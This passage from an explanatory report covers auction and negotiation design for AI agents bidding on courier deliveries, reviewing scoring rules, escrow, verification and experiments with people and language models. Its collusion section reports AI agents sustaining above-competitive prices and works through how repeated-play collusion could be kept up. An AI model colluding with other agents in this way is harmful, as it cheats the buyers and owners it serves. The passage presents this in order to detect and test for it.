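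A stricter rule would hold Z to its own promised score and pay it only 40 − 37 = 3 euros. It would penalize exaggeration much more than bad luck. If X honestly offered a score of 26, beat Z's honest 25 and then missed 18:00, it would receive 14 euros under the stricter rule and 15 under the milder one.

For terms that nobody can check, such as careful handling, the buyer can use a courier's record instead, for example by deducting points for past complaints. The buyer should not also deduct points for past lateness if it already charges the full penalty for late delivery. A courier that often arrives late will have included the expected penalties in its price, so a deduction would count the same risk twice.

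### What software agents can prove

A program can easily compare an arrival time with a deadline, or a location with an address, but whether the result is reliable depends on who recorded the time or location.

| Promise | Possible record | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| In the locker by 18:00 | The locker's log | Whether it is the right parcel, and undamaged |
| At the door by 18:00 | Location of the courier's phone | Whether the parcel was there too |
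| Handled with care | Usually none | Almost everything |

The courier can edit its own log, and the buyer saves 12 euros if it can make a punctual delivery look late. A record from a locker company or another outsider is therefore safer than one from either side. The contract also has to list acceptable excuses. Caltrans doesn't count days on which bad weather or a general strike stops the work, and a courier shouldn't pay a penalty because the owner wasn't at home.

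Terms have to be clear before anyone can enforce them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could tell from merchants' websites if an offer met its instructions. At the four large merchants examined in full, the published terms never confirmed that an offer did, because each merchant left either the total price or a refund term unclear. In a wider check of 330 online stores, an agent could work out the full price at only 18. An auction can avoid this problem by accepting only bids that fill in every scored term.

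Signed mandates make it harder to dispute what the parties agreed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification of a Google protocol for purchases by agents, defines one signed mandate for the purchase and another for the payment, each with a receipt. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, both mandates contain the same digital fingerprint of the merchant's signed offer. If somebody later changed the offer's deadline from "18:00" to "tomorrow", the fingerprint would no longer match. When the user is absent, the protocol also requires a check that the purchase stays within limits the user has signed.

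These signatures don't show that the parcel arrived or, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out, that the purchase was what the user wanted. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) notes that a valid payment can likewise go to a merchant that never delivers. It proposes a protocol for deciding whether a supplier has done its job. The protocol grades evidence by trustworthiness and blocks any significant payment unless the evidence meets a minimum grade that the parties agreed in advance. For example, a buyer and courier could agree that the courier's own log is not enough to release the money.

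Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the job is done, protects the buyer from paying too early and the courier from going unpaid. *TessPay* (2026) stores the user's request, the chosen offer and the payment terms before locking any money. The related *TessIndex* (2026) releases the money only after a group of outside verifiers agrees that the agent completed the task. These verifiers check records of digital actions, such as an agent's use of a tool. They could confirm that a parcel was recorded as delivered, but they would still depend on whoever made the record. *SoK* (2026), a review of blockchain payments between agents, likewise finds that existing designs do not reliably link payment to the outcome of a service.

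Escrow also covers only the money that the buyer has put in. Suppose X beats Z's score of 25 and promises to reach the depot by 18:00. If payment depends fully on the result, X should receive 27 euros if it is on time and 15 if it arrives tomorrow, and it should pay 25 if the parcel never arrives. The 27 euros in escrow are enough for the first two cases, but the third would require X to leave its own deposit. Highway contractors in California similarly provide a bond worth 10% of their bid, which they lose if they win and don't finish the job. A deposit of 25 euros is much harder to justify for a delivery that earns X a profit of 1 euro, so for small jobs the buyer may have to accept a smaller deposit and rely on the courier's record for the rest.

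## Testing how bidders behave

Theorems about truthful bidding assume that bidders know their own costs, understand the rules and do whatever earns them the most. But a courier's agent may misread the scoring rule, add a margin out of habit or accept a price below its cost. A designer can check for these errors by giving agents known costs, running the auction many times and comparing the results with what the theory predicts.

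### What to measure

The most common measure is the share of the possible surplus that an auction achieves. In the courier example, the maximum surplus is 28 euros. If X wins with a fast delivery to the door, the surplus is 23 euros, or 82% of the maximum. Of the missing 5 euros, 3 are lost because X didn't offer a fast delivery to the depot, which would have created a surplus of 26 euros. The other 2 are lost because X won instead of Y. The wrong configuration suggests that X's agent made a mistake, but the wrong winner may be the result of any courier's pricing.

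A high share can be less impressive than it looks. Picking one of the twelve pairings of courier and configuration at random would achieve 80% on average, so a tester should always calculate the average for random choice as a baseline.

The truthful-bid rate is the share of bids that reveal true costs or values. In a second-score auction, a truthful offer scores as much as the courier's pseudotype, or best surplus. Comparing only prices with costs can miss untruthful bids. X could ask exactly its cost of 37 euros for a fast delivery to the door, but the offer would score 23, below X's pseudotype of 26. The size of the gap between score and pseudotype matters too, because a courier that is always 1 cent off has a truthful-bid rate of zero. In a first-score auction, couriers should make offers that score below their pseudotypes, so the tester has to compare their bids with an equilibrium.

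Some agents accept deals that leave their owners worse off than no deal. A test for this should include cases where no price suits both sides, such as a buyer who values a delivery at 48 euros and a courier whose cost is 50. If the two agents agree on a price, at least one has made a mistake, but the agreement still raises the deal rate.

To measure delay, a tester can count the rounds and multiply the surplus by a discount factor for each round after the first. With a factor of 0.9, a surplus of 28 euros agreed in the third round counts as 28 × 0.9² = 22.68 euros. The factor should reflect how much value the bidders lose by waiting, since three rounds between programs may take only seconds.

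### People in the laboratory

In an experiment published in 2000, Bichler used call options, which give their holder the right to buy something later at a fixed price. The non-price term was the volatility of the underlying share or index. Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues (2023) report in *Bidding on price and quality* that Bichler's buyers did better in all three multi-attribute formats (sealed first-score, sealed second-score and open first-score) than in a price-only auction, while efficiency was similar.

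*Better, faster, cheaper* (Chen-Ritzo, Harrison and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment closer to the courier problem, because suppliers bid on lead time as well as price and quality. They bid in an ascending auction, with limited information about how the buyer valued each term. Both the buyer's gain and the suppliers' profits were higher than in a price-only auction, though Camboni and colleagues note that the improvement was smaller than the theory predicted. Camboni and colleagues also cite a 2010 study by Strecker of ascending auctions with three attributes, in which publishing the full scoring rule made the auctions more efficient but did not significantly help the buyer.

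Camboni and colleagues ran their own experiment to find out why people fall short of the theory. In each of 15 rounds, two students competed to supply a product of quality q at a price p, and the score was

50 + 2q − p.

It cost a student's firm q²/(4θ) to provide quality q, where θ was a secret number from 1 to 10 that measured the firm's efficiency. A student with θ = 5 should offer a quality of 20, which costs 20 to provide, at the equilibrium price of 28. This bid scores 62 and earns a profit of 8 if it wins. Students with θ = 5 made bids that scored about 15% lower on average. At a quality of 20, that would mean asking about 37 instead of 28.

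The experiment compared this auction with four simpler ones and had 72 students take part in each. The next table shows the results as percentages of the possible surplus, except in the last column, which compares the scores people offered with the equilibrium.

| What sellers could choose | Total surplus | Buyer keeps | Lost through wrong winner | Scores against theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and quality | 82.3 | 62.5 | 6.3 | −14.4% |
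| Quality, and one of two prices | 80.5 | 62.0 | 7.1 | −9.5% |
| Price, and one of two qualities | 80.1 | 59.7 | 5.7 | −6.0% |
| Quality only | 83.4 | 66.5 | 1.6 | +4.4% |
| Price only | About 61 | Lowest | 5.4 | No clear difference |

With equilibrium bids, the first auction would have produced about 91% of the possible surplus and left the buyer with about 71%. It still did far better than the price-only auction, as theory predicts. Surprisingly, an auction with a fixed price, in which sellers competed only on quality, did as well as the first.

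Camboni and colleagues blame the complexity of choosing both price and quality. Students who had to choose both took longer to decide, and sellers with the same costs made much more varied offers. Bidding errors, estimated with a statistical model, were also larger in these auctions, while students' aversion to risk was about the same in all five auctions. Students did better with experience, and in the last five rounds, scores in the first auction were only 7.5% below the equilibrium.

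Professional bidders may have similar difficulties. Camboni and colleagues applied a similar analysis to the Californian road contracts that Lewis and Bajari studied. It left 30% of the variation in promised completion times unexplained, compared with 28% for quality offers in the laboratory.

A program that calculates its best configuration exactly shouldn't have this problem, so the results are a weak guide to how such software would bid. They better support keeping the auction simple when people prepare the bids. One way to simplify it is to fix the fee and let couriers compete on terms, but the experimenters chose the best price using their knowledge of how sellers' costs were distributed. A buyer that sets the fee badly may overpay or get no offers.

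The choice of weights can affect the result more than bidders' mistakes do. In *Scoring Rules in Experimental Procurement*, Albano, Cipollone and colleagues gave each of 90 students a fixed quality level and let them choose only the price. Groups of five competed under a rule that gave either quality or price two thirds of the weight. The supplier with the highest potential score won 95% of the auctions when quality counted more but only 43% when price did, even though bids were closer to the equilibrium when price counted more.

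Many suppliers were almost equally good under the rule that favoured price. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, a supplier with a quality of 0.3 could reach a score of 0.555 without losing money, and one with 0.4 could reach 0.553. A tiny pricing error could therefore change the winner, but the resulting loss was also very small, so a tester who counts only wrong winners will exaggerate the damage.

People also bid truthfully more often in a clock auction, where the price rises steadily and bidders decide when to leave, than in a sealed second-price auction, although honesty is a dominant strategy in both. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) investigates why by adding a display of a rising clock to the sealed auction without changing its rules. The display removed about half of the difference, apparently because it leads bidders to compare each price with the next one. A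 courier auction could offer similar help by asking an agent whether it would still take the job at a score of 24, then 25, then 26.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes a comparable test for language models. Three bidders have values from 0 to 49 dollars, and the rules stay fixed while the instructions vary. Some instructions guide the model through the possible cases, and others state the best strategy. Comparing the results can help a designer see why a model bids untruthfully. If the model starts bidding truthfully once told the best strategy, it probably hadn't worked out that strategy itself.

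### Language models in auctions

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao tested two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, in sealed second-price auctions where only the price was open. The bidder with the highest value, 90, won all 30 of each model's trials. Llama 4 Scout always bid its exact value. Llama 3.1 did so only once (3.3% of trials), and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

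A designer learns little from the perfect allocation, because bids could be far off and still produce it. In the paper's example, the second-highest value is 65, so a bid of 75 still wins. Against a rival bidding 80, the same bid would have lost an item the bidder could have bought at a profit of 10. A bid of 100 would have lost money against a rival bidding 95. A useful test therefore includes close contests and varies the costs and values so that a model can't succeed by repeating one number.

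Thirty trials are also too few to show that a model is reliably truthful. A model that bids falsely 9% of the time has about a 6% chance of bidding truthfully in all 30 independent trials. It takes about 300 trials without a false bid to rule out a false-bid rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

Albayaydh and Zhao define a violation of truthfulness as a false report that changes the outcome in the bidder's favour. No false bid can do that in a correctly run second-price auction, so a violation would mean that the auction software has an error. A bidder could also misreport its value every time without committing a violation.

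The paper also includes a bargaining task without prices, in which two agents divide two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent values each unit of the first good at 2 and each unit of the second at 1, and the other agent has the opposite values. The maximum total value is 400, reached when each agent gets all of the good it values more. Splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum.

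The agents negotiated in free conversation, with a fixed message format, or with a fixed format and a program that checked their messages. The program sat between the agents and treated each message in one of three ways:

- It returned messages that broke a firm rule, such as an offer made after the deadline.
- It delivered suspicious messages but flagged them, for example when an agent's new offer was worse for that agent than its previous one.
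- It delivered all other messages unchanged.

It also recorded every message and what it did with each one. The next table shows the average share of the maximum value in successful negotiations, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Setup | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% (10.2) | 76.1% (9.3) |
| Fixed format | 75.8% (15.2) | 83.5% (6.6) |
| Fixed format with checks | 78.2% (8.3) | 82.8% (5.8) |

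The checks made results more consistent but had little effect on the average. Even with them, Llama 3.1 did only slightly better than an even split. Such checks can catch messages that break the negotiation's rules, but they can't detect that a bidder offering 75 values the item at 90, because the message is valid.

In another task, three agents had to divide five jobs among themselves, each knowing only its own costs. They agreed in just 1 of 24 trials, and that agreement achieved 52% of the possible value. Albayaydh and Zhao think the task was too hard for a small model because all three agents had to accept exactly the same division within six rounds. The agents also received the same strict formatting instructions in every setup by mistake, which may have contributed. Both explanations are guesses, since nobody had saved the conversations. Agents choosing a meeting point face a similar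 problem if everyone has to accept the same proposal, so a designer should also test a voting rule.

### Language models that bargain

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a supply-chain deal in which a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a total payment. The quantity is a non-price term, though the deals involved no deadlines or places. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. In the main experiment, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with a copy of itself, for 2,160 negotiations in total. The study compared the results with the equilibrium for fully rational agents.

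| Models | Rounds | Surplus before delay | Surplus after delay | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | – |
| Benchmark | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | – |

The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases, but almost a fifth of the baseline models' negotiations ended in a deal that lost money for one side, despite instructions to reject such offers. Liang and Xu recommend having a program check the profit before a weak model accepts an offer, which is easy for a courier's agent that knows its costs.

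The loss from delay depends on how impatient the agents are assumed to be. The discount factors ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 per round, and at 0.4 an agent that settles in the third round keeps only 16% of its profit. Liang and Xu call this a stress test, because a round between language models takes seconds and the delay may not harm their owners at all. The 66.2% figure would be realistic if, for example, a person had to approve every offer.

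The models also divided the surplus differently. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers received on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The discount factors in the instructions affected the division even more. A designer who compares two models should therefore have each play both sides, with the same instructions and a range of opponents.

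Bergemann and colleagues also found that separate measures were needed in their 15,000 negotiations, which were about price alone. The model that won the largest share of the surplus and the most deals opened with extreme offers and then made measured concessions. Models that conceded quickly did badly on both as buyers.

The same study trained smaller models to negotiate. Imitating good negotiations roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Further training by trial and error restored the number of deals but reduced the gain in surplus share. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a reward that treated sensibly walking away the same as accepting a bad deal. A poor measure can do more harm in training than in a test, because the model learns to optimise it.

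When two language models negotiate, it is hard to tell which of them caused a bad result. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TERMS-Bench, a test that replaces one of the models with a simulated opponent whose price limit, urgency and bargaining style are known. The test covers only price. Each of 13 agents took part in the same 1,800 negotiations, some of which had no acceptable price.

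An agent's average share of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero, is its deal rate multiplied by its average share in the deals it makes. An agent that reaches 90% of the possible deals and gets half of the surplus in each scores 45%, and so does one that reaches 60% of them and gets three quarters. The first needs to bargain harder and the second to close more deals.

Zhang and colleagues can also locate an agent's weakness by giving it more information. If the agent does much better once it knows the exact odds of each kind of opponent, it was bad at interpreting offers. An agent that still does badly when it knows everything about its opponent is bad at acting on what it knows. The leading models almost always made a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much they earned, how well they judged their opponents and how often they broke the rules.

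### Markets with many agents

In Project Deal, Anthropic ran four parallel versions of a market among its employees. In two of them, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. The 186 deals mentioned in the first section took place in an Opus-only market where the employees actually exchanged the goods afterwards.

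For the same item, Opus got 2.68 dollars more than Haiku as a seller and paid 2.45 dollars less as a buyer. These differences are large, since the median price was 12 dollars. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for 65 dollars and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for 38. As in Project Swap, the owner's negotiating instructions mattered less than the model.

People barely noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of both models' deals at almost exactly 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. Designers therefore can't rely on user complaints to find out that an agent bargains badly.

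Project Deal was almost entirely about price, although two agents arranged for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog. Magentic Marketplace, a set of simulations by Bansal and colleagues, includes more non-price terms. For example, customers may want particular dishes and free parking. The best models came close to the maximum total benefit when the search system worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as better quality.

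If a language model with this bias chose the winner of an auction, a courier could win by answering first, even for a parcel that isn't due until tomorrow. A program that applies the published formula doesn't have this problem. If a model must judge part of an offer, the designer can submit the same offers in different orders and check that the winner stays the same.

Much of the evidence on language models concerns price alone, with exceptions such as the multi-attribute auctions by Ahmed and colleagues mentioned in the first section. A designer can also turn the courier table into a test of deadlines and places. Each agent receives one row of costs and the scoring rule, and has to offer a configuration and a price. If the published value of speed then rises from 12 to 16 euros, Y and Z should switch to fast delivery, because speed costs each of them 15. X should keep offering fast delivery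 to the depot. An agent that gets the original case right but doesn't adjust may have been right by luck.

### Collusion and repeated play

A test of single auctions can miss what happens when the same agents meet every day. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite studies in which independent algorithms or AI agents kept prices above the competitive level in laboratory simulations and real markets. One explanation is that learning programs stop trying lower prices too early. These studies concern firms that set prices repeatedly, but couriers that often bid for the same buyer's parcels are in a similar position.

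Dominant strategies protect an auction only against agents acting alone, so a group can manipulate a second-score auction by colluding, as it can the Clarke tax. With honest bids, Y receives 22 euros. If X agrees not to bid, Z's score of 25 sets the price and Y receives 23. If Z doesn't bid either and the minimum score is zero, Y receives 48 euros and can share the extra 26 with the others. X can't gain by breaking the agreement, because it would have to lose money to beat Y. A minimum score of 20 would limit the price to 28 euros.

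In a single first-score auction, such an agreement is harder to maintain. If Y asks 48 euros for a slow delivery to the door, its offer scores zero. X can then ask 51 for a fast delivery to the depot, win with a score of 1 and earn 25 euros.

This changes when the auctions are repeated. Suppose the three couriers take turns winning first-score auctions with a score of zero, and compete fully from then on if anyone breaks the pattern. Each earns 25 to 28 euros on every third job, whereas under full competition Y would earn about 2 euros per job and the others nothing. With these costs, no courier gains by breaking the pattern as long as the chance of another job after each one is at least about 80%. The couriers don't need to exchange messages if each can see who won and at what price.

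Laboratory experiments often try to prevent collusion. Camboni and colleagues never paired the same students twice in a row, and Albano and colleagues kept groups together but gave no results until the end. A tester looking for collusion should instead let the same agents meet hundreds of times, show them past results and compare their bids with those of identical agents whose memory is wiped after each auction.

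Falling scores and bidders taking regular turns at winning are warning signs of collusion, but low scores alone don't prove it, since the students in Milan offered low scores with little opportunity to collude. Adding a truthful bidder with known costs is a more informative check. If the other agents then offer much better terms, competition was probably weak before. The test should also include groups of agents that run on the same model, because Hadfield and Koh warn that a company could sell agents that are good at keeping each other's prices high.

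### What to log

The experiments above show how easily poor records can lead a tester to misjudge agents. Albayaydh and Zhao first measured a success rate of 70% for Llama 3.1 in free conversation. After they corrected the program that detected agreements, the figure rose to 90%. They then read the three remaining failures and found that two were genuine deals. In one, the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms instead of a separate one. In the auction test, the program took the first number in a reply as the bid, so it sometimes recorded a number from the model's reasoning and made a truthful model look dishonest.

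| Record | What the designer can check |
|---|---|
| Assigned costs and values | Truthful bidding, loss-making deals and the best possible result |
| Original messages and extracted bids | Whether the software understood the agents |
| Scoring rule, all scores and payments | Whether the right courier won at the right price |
| Order and time of offers | Delay and any advantage from answering first |
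| Model version, instructions and settings | Why behaviour changed between tests |
| Owners of the agents and their earlier auctions | Signs of collusion |
| Promised and actual deliveries | Whether agents promise more than they can deliver |

Binding offers should have their own fields, separate from conversation. Bergemann and colleagues do this because a program can't always tell whether a price in a sentence is an offer, a hypothetical or a comparison. Each record also needs a label identifying the test case. Albayaydh and Zhao could not recalculate the value of the two deals they had rescued, because the log didn't show which set of preferences the agents had received.

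In a live auction, the designer doesn't know the couriers' true costs, so can't measure the truthful-bid rate directly. The designer has to rely on tests with assigned costs and should repeat them whenever an agent's model changes. An update could make an agent bid less truthfully without affecting who wins, so the designer would see nothing unusual until a close contest went to the wrong courier.
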